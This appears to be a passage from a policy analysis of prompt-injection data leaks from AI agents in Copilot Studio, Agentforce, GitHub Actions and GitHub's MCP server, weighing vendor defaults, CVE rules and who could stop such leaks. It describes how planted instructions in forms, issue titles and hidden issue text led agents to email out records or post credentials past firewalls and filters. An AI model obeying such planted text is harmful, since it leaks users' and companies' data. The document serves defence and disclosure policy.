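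The case for a fixable flaw is therefore strongest when customers would hardly miss the feature that leaks the data, as with images in Copilot Chat, and weakest when that feature is the reason people use the product, as with replies to support tickets. Rovo falls somewhere between the two, because a research assistant has to open web pages but has little reason to put the text of internal tickets in the addresses it opens. Atlassian could let Rovo open only addresses that the user typed or that a search returned. This restriction would preserve most of Rovo's usefulness and would have stopped the attack PromptArmor demonstrated.

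Even that rule would probably have gaps. In CamoLeak, Copilot only chose among addresses that Mayraz had prepared, so it didn't have to compose any. An attacker who supplied Rovo with enough links might get data out the same way, though much more slowly than by putting a whole ticket into one address.

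## Whether a risky default is a flaw or a configuration choice

A vendor can also block a route for data leaks by changing a default setting. Supabase's server, for example, has read-only mode off by default. When a leak depends on such a setting, vendors and researchers disagree about whether the vendor shipped a flaw or the customer made a configuration choice. The vendors involved in two leaks from April 2026 classified them differently, even though the attacks had nearly the same form.

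Capsule Security, a start-up in Tel Aviv, published ShareLeak and PipeLeak on 15 April. ShareLeak affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents, and PipeLeak affected Salesforce's Agentforce. On the same day, Capsule Security (2026) announced $7 million in funding for a product that controls agents as they run. It had also made a free tool that checks each tool call before an agent executes it, according to Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026). The company therefore gains if customers decide the platforms' own safeguards are inadequate.

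### Two similar leaks

In ShareLeak, an outsider writes instructions in the comment field of a SharePoint form. An agent that a company built in Copilot Studio processes the entry, looks up customers in the company's SharePoint lists and emails their details to the outsider. PipeLeak, like ForcedLeak, starts with a public sales form. When an employee asks the agent to review the new lead, it emails out the records of other leads. Salesforce's list of Trusted URLs doesn't prevent this, because the data leaves by email.

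The table draws on CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) and VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026). The row on defaults comes from two profiles by the security company Adversa AI, *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* and *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks*.

| | ShareLeak (Copilot Studio) | PipeLeak (Agentforce) |
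|---|---|---|
| Input | Comment field in a SharePoint form | Public sales form |
| What starts the agent | The form entry | An employee's request to review the lead |
| Data the agent could read | Connected SharePoint lists | Lead records, with no limit that Capsule could find |
| Exit | Email through Outlook | Email through the agent's own tool |
| Default for human approval | Autonomous agents act without it | Off for actions that customers build |
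| Vendor's first ruling | Vulnerability, with a CVE | "Configuration-specific" |

PipeLeak and ShareLeak differ most clearly in what starts the agent. In PipeLeak, an employee is present and could answer an approval prompt. ShareLeak needs no user action, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), so Microsoft could less easily argue that someone should have been checking.

Salesforce's word "configuration" fits both products, since Copilot Studio customers also build the agent, connect the data and give it a way to send email. Microsoft still treated the leak as its own flaw, scoring it 7.5 on CVSS and rating it critical on its own severity scale. stack.watch's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists the CVE as command injection, which means the software builds a command from outside input without making that input harmless. This matches Capsule's account,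 in which Copilot Studio joined the form's text directly to the agent's instructions. Neither CSO Online nor VentureBeat attributes the way the text was joined to a customer's setting.

Microsoft had also treated a data leak as a product flaw in 2025. In a case the Cloud Security Alliance published, researchers got a Copilot Studio agent to leak data. Although they had built and configured the agent themselves, Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it within two months.

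### The order of the statements

Capsule found ShareLeak on 24 November 2025, according to VentureBeat. Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December and deployed a patch on 15 January 2026. The CVE record followed on 22 January, as Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) shows, almost three months before Capsule publicly described the attack.

Salesforce's position changed around the time of publication. It had told Capsule that the prompt injection was real but that the exfiltration was "configuration-specific", and had suggested optional human approval. VentureBeat's first article reported this advice and said that PipeLeak had no CVE or advisory. After the article appeared, a Salesforce spokesperson said that the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that approval was now on by default when an agent sends email. The only source here for this later statement is Claw Times, a news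 site that credits VentureBeat and dates the statement to the day of publication.

Salesforce therefore made its ruling before the press coverage and announced the new default after it. It is unclear when the company changed the default. In July 2026, Salesforce's *Security Advisories* page had no entry for PipeLeak, but its newest entry was from October 2025, so the company may have stopped updating it.

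Short summaries leave out the disagreement. CISO Whisperer's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* describes both cases as patched flaws, although Salesforce had not accepted that description of PipeLeak.

### Whether Microsoft's patch failed

VentureBeat reports that Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious during Capsule's testing, but the data left Copilot Studio anyway. Software meant to prevent data loss didn't react because the agent used an Outlook action that it was allowed to use. The article doesn't support the conclusion that data still left after the January patch, although its headline suggests this and Claw Times writes that the patch "didn't hold".

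Neither VentureBeat nor CSO Online reports that Capsule repeated the attack after the patch. VentureBeat also advises companies to look for signs of theft between 24 November and 15 January, and that end date would be odd if the leak had stayed open. Most likely, Capsule got past Microsoft's safeguards before the patch, and the headline conflated the two events.

The failed safeguard is still relevant to defaults because somebody decided that Copilot Studio should flag a suspicious request and then let it proceed. The press accounts don't say whether a customer could have made it block the request instead, or what the patch changed. Adversa AI's profile, apparently written after the disclosure, still describes autonomous agents in Copilot Studio as acting without approval for each action. If that is right, Microsoft accepted that it had a flaw but kept this default, whereas Salesforce changed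 its default while disputing the flaw.

### Approval and autonomy

Capsule objected to Salesforce's ruling. Its chief executive, Naor Paz, told VentureBeat, "If the human should approve every single operation, it's not really an agent." Capsule also argued that the deeper problem was insecure defaults.

Paz's objection has some force against Salesforce's first answer. Companies buy Agentforce so that employees don't have to watch every step, and an agent that is safe only under constant supervision isn't quite what they paid for. But the later change covers only email, so an agent could still read a lead, look up the company's history and draft a reply by itself, then ask for approval once before sending.

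The two objections also conflict, since Salesforce answered the complaint about defaults by turning on the kind of approval that Paz had dismissed. Capsule doesn't seem to reject approval altogether. TechTarget's *News brief* reports that Capsule recommended manual oversight, and CSO Online reports that it wanted strict controls on outgoing email. Capsule could also benefit commercially from arguing against human approval, because it sells a product that uses small language models to check each tool call.

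Some other defaults would interrupt people less. VentureBeat advises Copilot Studio customers to let agents email only addresses inside the company. That rule would have stopped both demonstrations, but it would also keep a sales agent from answering a lead. An exception for the lead's own address would reopen the leak, because the attacker filled in the form and can supply the address. Salesforce would have to restrict the email's contents, for example by keeping other leads' records out of a reply, which is harder to enforce once a model has rewritten the data.

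A cap on the number of records an agent may read for one request would at least limit the damage. Capsule found no such cap in its tests, and Paz said the agent would have gone on to leak the whole customer database.

### Who chose the setting

Salesforce treats an agent's configuration as the customer's choice. *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents* tells administrators that "it's up to you to configure Agentforce securely". Under its shared responsibility model, Salesforce secures the platform, and the customer decides what an agent may read and do.

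Adversa AI gives this answer some support. It attributes PipeLeak to custom sub-agents, which are specialized parts of an agent that a customer builds. It also writes that Salesforce's ready-made email actions ask for approval by default, while custom actions do not. If so, the leak depended on how the customer had built the agent. But its profile was current in August 2026, so it doesn't show whether the ready-made actions already asked for approval when Capsule ran its test.

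A customer who builds an action has not necessarily decided that it should run without approval. Every custom action has an `IsConfirmationRequired` field, and Salesforce's developer reference still listed its default as false in August 2026, four months after the announced change. A customer who never noticed the field ends up with the same setting as one who considered approval and decided against it. Unless the reference omits an exception for email, the new default covers actions that Salesforce supplies but not custom actions, and Adversa AI places PipeLeak among the custom ones.

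Salesforce could defend this default. A custom action can run the customer's own code, so the platform can't easily tell whether it will look up an order or email a stranger, and asking for approval every time would interrupt a lot of harmless work. Microsoft accepts more interruptions in another product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which by default asks before sending data to any plugin. Users can normally turn off the prompt for requests that fetch data, but not for requests that create, change or delete it.

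Salesforce itself is stricter with partners, the companies that package Agentforce actions for others to install. Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* requires partners to have the agent always ask before it sends an email on the user's behalf. Partners therefore may not ship an email action with the setting a customer's own action has by default, although a stricter rule makes sense for packages because the customer who installs one didn't write it.

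### Whether a customer could have foreseen the risk

Customers had some warning. In August 2025 Salesforce turned on confirmation for ten standard actions, such as resetting a password or commenting on a support case, and gave prompt injection as the reason. It recommended that customers do the same for sensitive custom actions. ForcedLeak became public a month later. An administrator who followed both announcements could have concluded that an agent reading sales leads shouldn't send email without confirmation.

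An administrator who relied on Salesforce's general guidance might not have learned about prompt injection or the confirmation setting. The best-practices guide, which is about agents that serve customers, covers permissions, authentication and input checks but mentions neither. News of the Trusted URLs fix could also have led administrators to think Salesforce had solved the problem with sales forms. Salesforce does offer a detector for prompt injection, but PromptArmor describes it as an optional beta feature and writes that Salesforce appears to train AI on customers' data while it is on, so a careful customer might well decline it.

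The same evidence counts against Salesforce. It had known about ForcedLeak since July 2025 and could change the default for all customers at once, whereas each customer had to find the setting alone. If the risk was easy to foresee, it is harder to explain why Salesforce made approval optional for an agent that read text from strangers and could send email.

Some risky defaults are hard for anyone to spot. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, describes an agent that could email the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could contain outside images, which can leak data as they did in ForcedLeak. The default still sounds harmless because the emails go only to the person who already has the data. Microsoft's designers apparently missed the risk, so it would be unreasonable to expect an ordinary customer to catch it.

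### Whether a safer default concedes a flaw

Salesforce's change of default looks like an admission that its product was flawed. So does the word "remediated", because a vendor normally remediates faults in its own product, not in one customer's configuration.

But if people treated every safer default as a confession, vendors would have a reason to leave risky ones in place. Salesforce called its August 2025 changes "proactive", and it would be strange to conclude that canceling an order through Agentforce had been a vulnerability until the day Salesforce added a prompt. (The company already knew about ForcedLeak by then, so the changes may not have been entirely proactive.)

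In the April change, Salesforce turned on approval for email actions, judging that customers could tolerate the interruptions. It can no longer argue that a safer default would be impractical for those actions. But the old setting could still have been a reasonable choice for a customer who understood the risk, such as one whose agent emailed only colleagues and never read a public form.

### What would settle the question

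A published baseline of the minimum settings a vendor considers safe would help most. If a product's defaults fell below that baseline, the vendor could hardly call the result the customer's choice. Salesforce's rule for partners comes close to such a baseline, but it is undated, so it may be newer than PipeLeak, and it doesn't apply to actions that customers build for themselves. If Salesforce extended the rule to those actions, the default of false would be a defect by the company's own standard.

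Data on real settings would show whether customers were choosing their approval setting or just keeping the default. Administrators can filter and group their actions by `IsConfirmationRequired`, so a company can count how many of its own actions run without approval, and Salesforce could presumably do the same across all its customers. If, say, 95% of custom email actions had approval off before April, the default would have determined how the product behaved for nearly everyone, and "configuration-specific" would be misleading. If most customers had turned approval on, Capsule's setup would look like the exception Salesforce implied it was.

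Figures from after April would also test Paz's objection. If many customers turned approval back off for the email actions that now have it, they would have made the choice Salesforce attributed to them, and Paz could cite this as evidence that approval makes agents less useful.

Capsule could also specify whether its agent in PipeLeak sent the records with Salesforce's ready-made email action or a custom one. If the agent used the ready-made action with its original settings, the customer contributed to the leak only by switching on a feature as Salesforce had supplied it. Salesforce could specify whether the new default applies to agents that customers built before April, since those agents may still be reading public forms.

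## Why most of these disclosures have no CVE

Microsoft assigned a CVE to ShareLeak, but Salesforce didn't assign one to PipeLeak, although in both cases an outsider's form entry made an agent email out business records. The CVE Program's rules allow this difference because a vendor usually decides first whether a flaw in its own product gets a CVE. A leak might have no CVE because the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability, because the vendor fixed a hosted service for everyone at once, because no single product is at fault, or because nobody requested one.

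### What counts as a vulnerability

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. After a semicolon, the definition adds conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". It isn't clear whether this second half restates the first or widens it. In the dispute over GitHub's MCP server, GitHub can use the first half to argue that the server has no weakness because it never exceeded the token's permissions. A researcher can use the second half to argue that the leak violated an implicit policy, since everyone expects the contents of a private repository to stay off public pages.

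The current rules took effect on 25 August 2026, and two of the changes matter for agents. One is that getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique, meaning one that can only work some of the time, should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Noma reworded the GitLost instruction until Copilot complied, which would probably not qualify by itself because nobody expects a model to refuse every malicious request. The gap in Salesforce's Content Security Policy probably would qualify, since the list of trusted sites contained an identifiable error. According to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*, the program's AI working group, formed in August 2024, had suggested a similar distinction early on.

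The other change adds guidance on default settings. A CNA should treat an insecure default as a vulnerability, particularly if its effects are surprising or poorly documented. It may make an exception for a default that is well documented and widely known. It should not treat a well-documented change that an authorized user makes to the defaults as a vulnerability.

This guidance helps some vendors more than others. Supabase now warns customers prominently about production data, and Noma's GitLost workflow depended on access that a customer has to add. Salesforce would find the guidance harder to use, because its customers' custom actions run without approval unless someone notices the relevant field. But the guidance came four months after PipeLeak, and it is mostly recommendations that CNAs don't have to follow. Insecure defaults are also a fairly new subject for the CVE program. In January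 2025 the CVE Board (2025), which approves the rules, still listed a vote on allowing CVEs for them as a topic for a future meeting.

### Who decides, and how to dispute a refusal

If a vendor calls something a vulnerability in its own product, other CNAs should agree. There is no such rule for when a vendor denies that something is a vulnerability, but a vendor that is a CNA still gets the first opportunity to decide whether to assign a CVE. If it refuses, the researcher's options depend on whether the flaw is public.

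If a vendor sees no vulnerability, the researcher has to use the CVE program's dispute process before publication. CNAs should try to settle the disagreement with the people involved before starting that process. The dispute policy dates from July 2025, according to VulDB's *CNA Rules*.

The process is quicker after publication. If the vendor declines to assign a CVE, doesn't answer within 72 hours or has announced in advance that it won't assign one, the decision passes to a Root, an organization that supervises a group of CNAs. The Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds one, it must have another CNA assign the number within 72 hours of learning about the refusal.

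Salesforce's Root is MITRE, the nonprofit that also administers the CVE program. Once ForcedLeak was public, someone who thought it deserved a CVE could probably have asked Salesforce for one, waited three days and then taken the request to MITRE.

None of this happens until someone contacts the CNA, so a missing CVE doesn't prove that anyone refused one. A researcher who already has a fix, a bounty and press coverage may see little reason to ask. Reporting terms can also discourage people, as one participant in the Hacker News thread about Supabase complained. Since August, a CNA has had to offer a way to request a CVE without terms that would interfere with publishing it, or lose its right to decide first whether to assign a CVE.

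A researcher who wins the argument for a CVE may get one marked "disputed", with an explanation in the record. In October 2025 the CVE Board discussed records that stay disputed permanently. Some participants suggested having a group with several perspectives make a final ruling, while others preferred to show both positions and let users decide. A disputed CVE might suit the GitHub leak, because Invariant Labs and GitHub largely agree on what the agent did but disagree on what to call it.

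### Hosted services

The CVE Program used to leave out most hosted services under an older rule that, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, limited CVEs to products a customer controls or can install. This made sense when the main purpose of CVEs was to tell administrators what to patch. Under the current rules, a CNA must not decide whether to assign a CVE based solely on the type of technology, such as cloud services or AI. A record that covers only hosted services is tagged as such and can identify the affected product by date instead of version.

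Vendors still have a lot of discretion over whether to assign a CVE. They should disclose a flaw and assign it a CVE if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone outside the company has to act or assess a risk. But a vendor that has already repaired its own servers can argue that customers have nothing left to do.

OpenAI (2025) has a written policy along these lines. It generally assigns CVEs for flaws in software it distributes, but not for flaws on its servers. It does not assign them for misconfigurations, and the policy does not cover jailbreaks or other questions of model behavior. Its position on servers is hard to reconcile with the rule on technology unless OpenAI's real reason is that its customers don't need to act. Such a policy may also count as refusing in advance, in which case a researcher with a public finding could go straight to the Root.

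Customers can have work to do even after a central fix. Salesforce's list of trusted URLs, for example, couldn't recover data an attacker had already taken. A company with a public sales form would have needed to know which weeks of its records to check.

Microsoft assigns CVEs to such flaws more readily. In June 2024 it announced that it would assign them to critical vulnerabilities in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install. A year later, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a data leak through Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. An outsider sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and send private data out in an image address. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

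Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, rated it critical and assigned CVE-2025-32711. EchoLeak closely resembles ForcedLeak, which also combined a stranger's text with an image address in a hosted product. Microsoft's CVE shows that a vulnerability can receive one even when it involves prompt injection in a hosted product, though that doesn't oblige Salesforce to assign one. ShareLeak received a CVE under the same practice.

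### Salesforce's installed and hosted agents

Salesforce is a good test of whether hosting explains a missing CVE, because it is a CNA and makes both hosted and installed agents. On 4 November 2025, less than two months after ForcedLeak became public, it published two CVEs for Agentforce Vibes, a coding assistant that developers install as an editor extension. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64320* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government database, describes code injection in versions before 3.2.0. GCVE's *CVE-2025-64321* (2025), from a European database, describes a flaw that let an attacker alter configuration files in versions before 3.3.0.

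Salesforce attributed both to CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a catalog of types of weakness, and CWE-1427 covers software that builds a model's prompt from outside input without making any instructions in it harmless. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the category in June 2024, according to CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*. According to CIRCL's *CWE-1427*, a model often can't tell which instructions are malicious. The catalog's maintainers therefore treat this as a software weakness even though developers can't reliably remove it.

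By November 2025, Salesforce had accepted that mishandled instructions in a prompt could be a vulnerability and had assigned a CVE to one. ForcedLeak involved much the same weakness but apparently has no CVE, most likely because of how the products are hosted. Developers had to update Vibes themselves, while Salesforce could change Agentforce for every customer.

Two records are too few to establish a policy, though. The Vibes flaws let an attacker change files or inject code, while ForcedLeak exposed customer records. Salesforce may therefore have had other reasons for treating them differently. It also publishes few CVEs of any kind, and GCVE counted none from the company in the 180 days to mid-October 2026. That is less surprising for a company that mostly sells hosted software.

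CVE-2024-3303 covers a more similar leak in GitLab, a competitor of GitHub. The flaw let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. A researcher reported it through GitLab's bug bounty, and CIRCL lists it under CWE-1427 with three ranges of affected versions. Many companies run GitLab on their own servers and needed those version numbers to know whether to update. A leak of private data through prompt injection can therefore get a CVE, at least when customers have to install the fix.

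### When no single product is at fault

The leak through GitHub's MCP server depended on the model, the client, the server and the user's token together. A CVE has to name at least one product that is or might be affected.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVEs to models because nearly all of them are open to the same families of attack, so a CVE for one would restate a known problem without identifying what to fix. NVIDIA compares this with SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the flaw is in the application, which fails to check user input. NVIDIA publishes models itself, so it has an interest in this argument. But the CVE Program's AI working group reached a similar view when it drafted guidance on CVEs for AI products, including when prompt injection should get one. In October 2025, it told the CVE Board that most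 problems arise in applications.

Even without the model, the client and the server remain to be considered. The CVE rules have a test for products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functions. If those functions can be used securely, each product that uses them insecurely gets its own CVE. Otherwise, a single CVE covers all of the products.

The test gives awkward results for MCP. A client can use GitHub's server more safely, for example by limiting each session to one repository, as Invariant Labs recommended. If that counts as a secure way to use the server, every client without such a limit would need its own CVE, which the clients' makers would be unlikely to accept. If it doesn't, a single CVE would have to cover the server's basic functions, which GitHub has already said work correctly. A CNA that can't tell which case applies should assign separate CVEs.

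*CSAI Is Now Issuing CVEs for MCP Servers* (Dumbris, 2026) reports that the Cloud Security Alliance's CSAI Foundation has become a CNA with MCP servers explicitly in its scope, which has given researchers another place to take such cases since April 2026. The new CNA should be most useful for servers whose makers are not CNAs. MITRE also runs a CNA of last resort, typically for products whose supplier has no CNA. Neither is likely to change much for GitHub's server, because GitHub is a CNA and would still decide first whether to assign a CVE.

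AI companies that find flaws in other firms' software may get a similar role in assigning CVEs, with a similar limit. Under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, they cannot assign a CVE to a product whose supplier is a CNA, or for an attack that works only in an installation the supplier doesn't support. If the second rule applied to everyone, Supabase could cite it, since it describes its server as designed only for development and testing. A researcher could respond that Supabase also gives advice to customers who connect the server to real data.

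### Comment and Control

Several of these reasons apply to Guan's attack on three agents in GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. Guan named the attack Comment and Control and published it on 15 April 2026, after testing two of the agents with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. The details below come mainly from ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a repost of Guan's account.

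Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for security flaws. Guan put instructions in the title of a pull request, and the agent posted credentials in a public comment as though they were one of its findings. Google's Gemini CLI Action, which works on issues, published its own API key in a comment. Workflows like these can start when an outsider opens a pull request or an issue, without any employee prompting the agent.

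The third agent was GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which somebody has to assign to an issue. Guan put the instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display, so the person assigning it would see only a harmless request. GitHub had also protected this agent with a network firewall, a scan for secrets, and a filter to keep credentials away from its commands. The attack still got credentials past all three and out through a pull request, which the firewall had to allow because the agent's job is to write pull requests.

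Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025. Besides paying $100 and expanding its documentation, it blocked one command. It also told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Google paid $1,337. (The Next Web called this amount undisclosed, but Guan's account and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* both give the figure.)

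GitHub first dismissed the report as a known issue. After Guan sent it code from Copilot showing that GitHub had built the filter to prevent this kind of theft, it paid $500 in March 2026 but called the problem "a previously identified architectural limitation". None of the three companies had published an advisory or assigned a CVE by the time Guan's post appeared.

GitHub came closest to denying that there was a flaw. Its wording does little to justify withholding a CVE, because the CVE rules don't exempt problems that are already known or that come from a product's architecture. GitHub could instead argue that no CVE is needed because it hosts the Copilot agent and can change it for everyone. But its parent company, Microsoft, had already assigned CVEs to EchoLeak and ShareLeak, so the same corporate group has assigned CVEs for some flaws in hosted agents and not for others.

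Anthropic and Google had less excuse. A customer who uses their agents in a workflow can stay on an old version indefinitely, and Anthropic had rated its own flaw critical. Anthropic did not become a CNA until 28 July 2026, according to Callahan's *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*, another article from Forkast's apparent AI writer. But a company doesn't need to be a CNA to get a CVE, and GitHub assigned one to another Anthropic product that June.

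It's also possible that nobody requested CVEs. Guan criticized the lack of CVEs and advisories, but the post doesn't mention requesting a CVE from any of the companies. Once the findings were public, Guan could have asked the relevant CNAs for CVEs and gone to a Root if they declined.

### Two related flaws that did get CVEs

Researchers presented related findings in August 2026. Two of the flaws had CVEs, both published in June.

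CVE-2026-54316 concerns Claude Code's web-fetching tool. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), Anthropic had approved every address on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models. An attacker who misled the agent could make it contact their page there without asking the user, and extract private data through the pattern of requests. A researcher reported this through HackerOne, and Anthropic published an advisory on 13 June, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316*. GitHub's CNA published the CVE ten days later.

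The CVE Program's official record, *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), attributes the flaw to an overly permissive list of allowed inputs and two other weaknesses, neither of which is CWE-1427. An attacker still had to get the agent to read their instructions, but the record describes that as a condition for the attack and the faulty list as the vulnerability. Anthropic could correct the list without making Claude any better at recognizing instructions from an attacker.

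CVE-2026-12537 is ordinary command injection and has even less to do with prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't have to mislead a model. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) describes how a malicious settings file could make Google's Gemini CLI run an attacker's code before the program's sandbox had started. Google published an advisory on 24 April, two months before the CVE, according to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026).

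The flaw also affected the Gemini action for GitHub that Guan had attacked, so Google had two serious reports about the same product. Only the conventional bug received a CVE.

| Finding | Vendor's known response | First fixed version | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Guan) | Blocked one command | None reported | None at publication |
| Gemini CLI Action (Guan) | Added instructions for the model | None reported | None at publication |
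| Copilot coding agent (Guan) | Exploring further restrictions | None reported | None at publication |
| Claude Code page fetching | Corrected the list of approved sites | 2.1.163 | CVE-2026-54316 |
| Gemini CLI settings file | Tightened checks on untrusted folders and tools | 0.39.1, or 0.1.22 for the GitHub action | CVE-2026-12537 |

Anthropic scored Guan's finding at 9.4, while CVE-2026-54316 is rated only medium, so severity doesn't explain which findings received CVEs. Each of the two findings with CVEs involved a mistake in conventional software that a later version corrected. Guan's findings had partial remedies at best. SecurityWeek reports that Guan expected the attack on Anthropic's tool to keep working in principle with different instructions, but had not fully tested this after the change. Guan thought Google's new instructions left the agent just as exposed because it still had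 the same tools.

### Whether a CVE would help

The Next Web argues that CVEs would help users pinned to old versions. Teams often pin an action to one version so that an unexpected update can't break or compromise their workflow. They keep that version until something, such as a scanner alert based on a CVE, prompts them to change it.

A CVE also gives everyone the same name for a flaw. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security described this as the purpose of the program. Ray Carney of Tenable added that a CVE establishes that a vulnerability exists, but not whether it should be fixed first. On this view, a CVE can be useful even when there is no patch to install. For example, a CVE would make it harder to describe ShareLeak and PipeLeak as two patched flaws when only Microsoft had accepted that description.

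The case against assigning a CVE is strongest for leaks like the one through GitHub's MCP server. A CVE for the server's ability to pass strangers' text to an agent would cover every version, including future ones, so no update would clear the scanner warning. Customers could narrow the token's permissions, but a scanner that checks version numbers wouldn't detect the change. Security teams would probably learn to ignore the alert.

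More CVEs would also add work to an already overstretched system. At the July forum, Daniel Larson of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said that CNAs of last resort may have to decide based on incomplete technical information while overloaded suppliers struggle to confirm it. Even a simple record can contain errors. GCVE's copy of CVE-2025-64321 lists the first safe version of Agentforce Vibes as 3.3.0 in one field and 3.2.0 in another, so a scanner using the wrong field would report a vulnerable version as safe.

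These objections are weaker for Comment and Control. Two of Guan's three targets were tools whose versions customers choose, and Anthropic had made a specific code change that a CVE could have listed as a partial fix. A record could also have included Guan's advice to remove tools and credentials that the agent didn't need, and customers arguably need a warning more when they can't wait for a patch. Under the rules, CNAs should assign a CVE whether or not a fix is available, and they should favor assignment if they can't reach a clear decision.

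An advisory could have provided much of that warning without a CVE. GitHub had reviewed Google's April advisory and added it to its own database, which can trigger Dependabot alerts, so projects using Gemini CLI could have received an alert long before the flaw had a CVE. Customers of the agents in Guan's report had neither an advisory nor a CVE, and the lack of an advisory probably mattered more to them.

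### Other registries

Several other catalogs cover attacks on AI, but they record different things than CVE does. MITRE ATLAS describes techniques for attacking AI systems. A security team can use it to recognize that ForcedLeak and EchoLeak involved the same kind of attack, but not to find out whether either affected product has been fixed. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, ranks prompt injection first in its Top 10 list of risks for applications built on language models. The list is useful to developers designing agents, but much less useful to customers deciding which software to update.

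The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm and near-harm involving AI. Most of the leaks in the vendor disputes don't fit well there because they are demonstrations in which researchers attacked their own accounts. Despite its name, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is building a taxonomy of AI failures at different stages of development, according to Zafran, which sells vulnerability management software. Zafran argues that the lack of CVE-like identifiers for AI problems delays fixes.

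Prompt injection is also hard to track within the CVE list itself. Vendors do use CWE-1427, the category for prompt injection. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes an August 2026 entry for Amazon agent tools, in which a crafted prompt could bypass the human approval step. But the US National Vulnerability Database filed CVE-2025-64321 under CWE-94, a general category for code injection, although Salesforce had chosen CWE-1427. A count of only the CVEs under CWE-1427 would miss CVE-2026-54316, even though exploiting it requires injecting instructions. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used a system of AI agents to categorize AI-related entries from 2021 to 2025.

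## Which party can stop the leak

A CNA applying the CVE rules can't easily say which product was at fault in the GitHub leak. Another way to test the vendors' claims is to ask who could have stopped the leak. The outsider's issue had to reach the agent, the agent had to open a private file, and the contents had to end up on a public page. Someone could have prevented each step, usually by giving up something customers want.

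### Keeping the stranger's text out

GitHub's MCP server can withhold the issue from the agent. In lockdown mode, which customers have to turn on, the server filters content from public repositories so that an agent sees only text by people with push access. According to GitHub, the server returns an error if the agent requests anyone else's issue or pull request, and drops outsiders' comments and reviews from the results. DevClass had called a similar proposal crude in 2025. If the filter also covers lists of issues, as the documentation implies, it would have stopped the Invariant attack.

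Lockdown would also have kept the agent from doing most of its job. The owner had asked it to look at the open issues, and with lockdown on, a maintainer who works alone would get back only their own issues. GitHub's documentation for Agentic Workflows lists sorting issues filed by the public and spotting spam among the jobs for which teams can turn lockdown off.

Lockdown mode can also block text from trusted authors. In Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026), a developer turned it on and requested two issues from a project they didn't belong to, one written by an outsider and the other by someone who apparently had push access. Both requests failed because the developer's token couldn't look up either author's permissions. This was a small test, with two requests and one token, but it suggests that lockdown mode suits people working on their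 own projects and not people reading someone else's.

GitHub has a more flexible filter for Agentic Workflows. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes levels of trust that depend on who wrote a text and whether a maintainer has vetted it. A maintainer can promote a stranger's issue with a label or, if the team allows it, an emoji reaction. GitHub's blog post attributes a similar decision to trust to users, but here the maintainer actually makes it, after reading the issue. But somebody has to read the issues first, which is part of the work the agent was supposed to take over. The filter also treats everything in a private repository as approved, so it doesn't help a team that copies customers' messages into one.

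By default, the MCP server strips invisible characters and hidden formatting from issues and pull requests before the agent receives them. This protection has little downside and keeps the agent from reading instructions that a person looking at the page can't see, but it doesn't stop visible instructions.

This is consistent with GitHub's claim that the server had no flaw, because that claim is about access, and the server never returned a file that the token didn't cover. But lockdown mode undercuts Invariant Labs' claim that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing the server, because the server can check who wrote an issue without access to the conversation. Customers can also hold GitHub to its description of the setting. If a stranger's issue got through lockdown mode, the server would have failed, whatever the token allowed.

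### Keeping private files out of reach

The user could have stopped the leak with a narrower token. GitHub lets users create tokens that cover only chosen repositories, and a token for the Pac-Man project alone would have kept the agent out of the private repositories, however badly the issue misled it. In its README for the server, GitHub tells users to enable the permissions they "feel comfortable granting", which is little help to someone who doesn't know what a planted issue can do.

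A narrow token also makes the agent less useful. A bug in a public project may come from a private library, and an agent that can't open the library can't find the bug. Invariant Labs calls token permissions rigid because the user has to set them before the work starts, while the files the agent needs depend on what it finds.

GitHub's permissions are fine enough to separate one repository from another, but Supabase's were still too coarse in May 2026 to restrict every client's access. Even very fine permissions wouldn't prevent every leak. A token can forbid reading a private file or writing to a public page, but if it allows both, it can't stop the file's text from ending up on the page.

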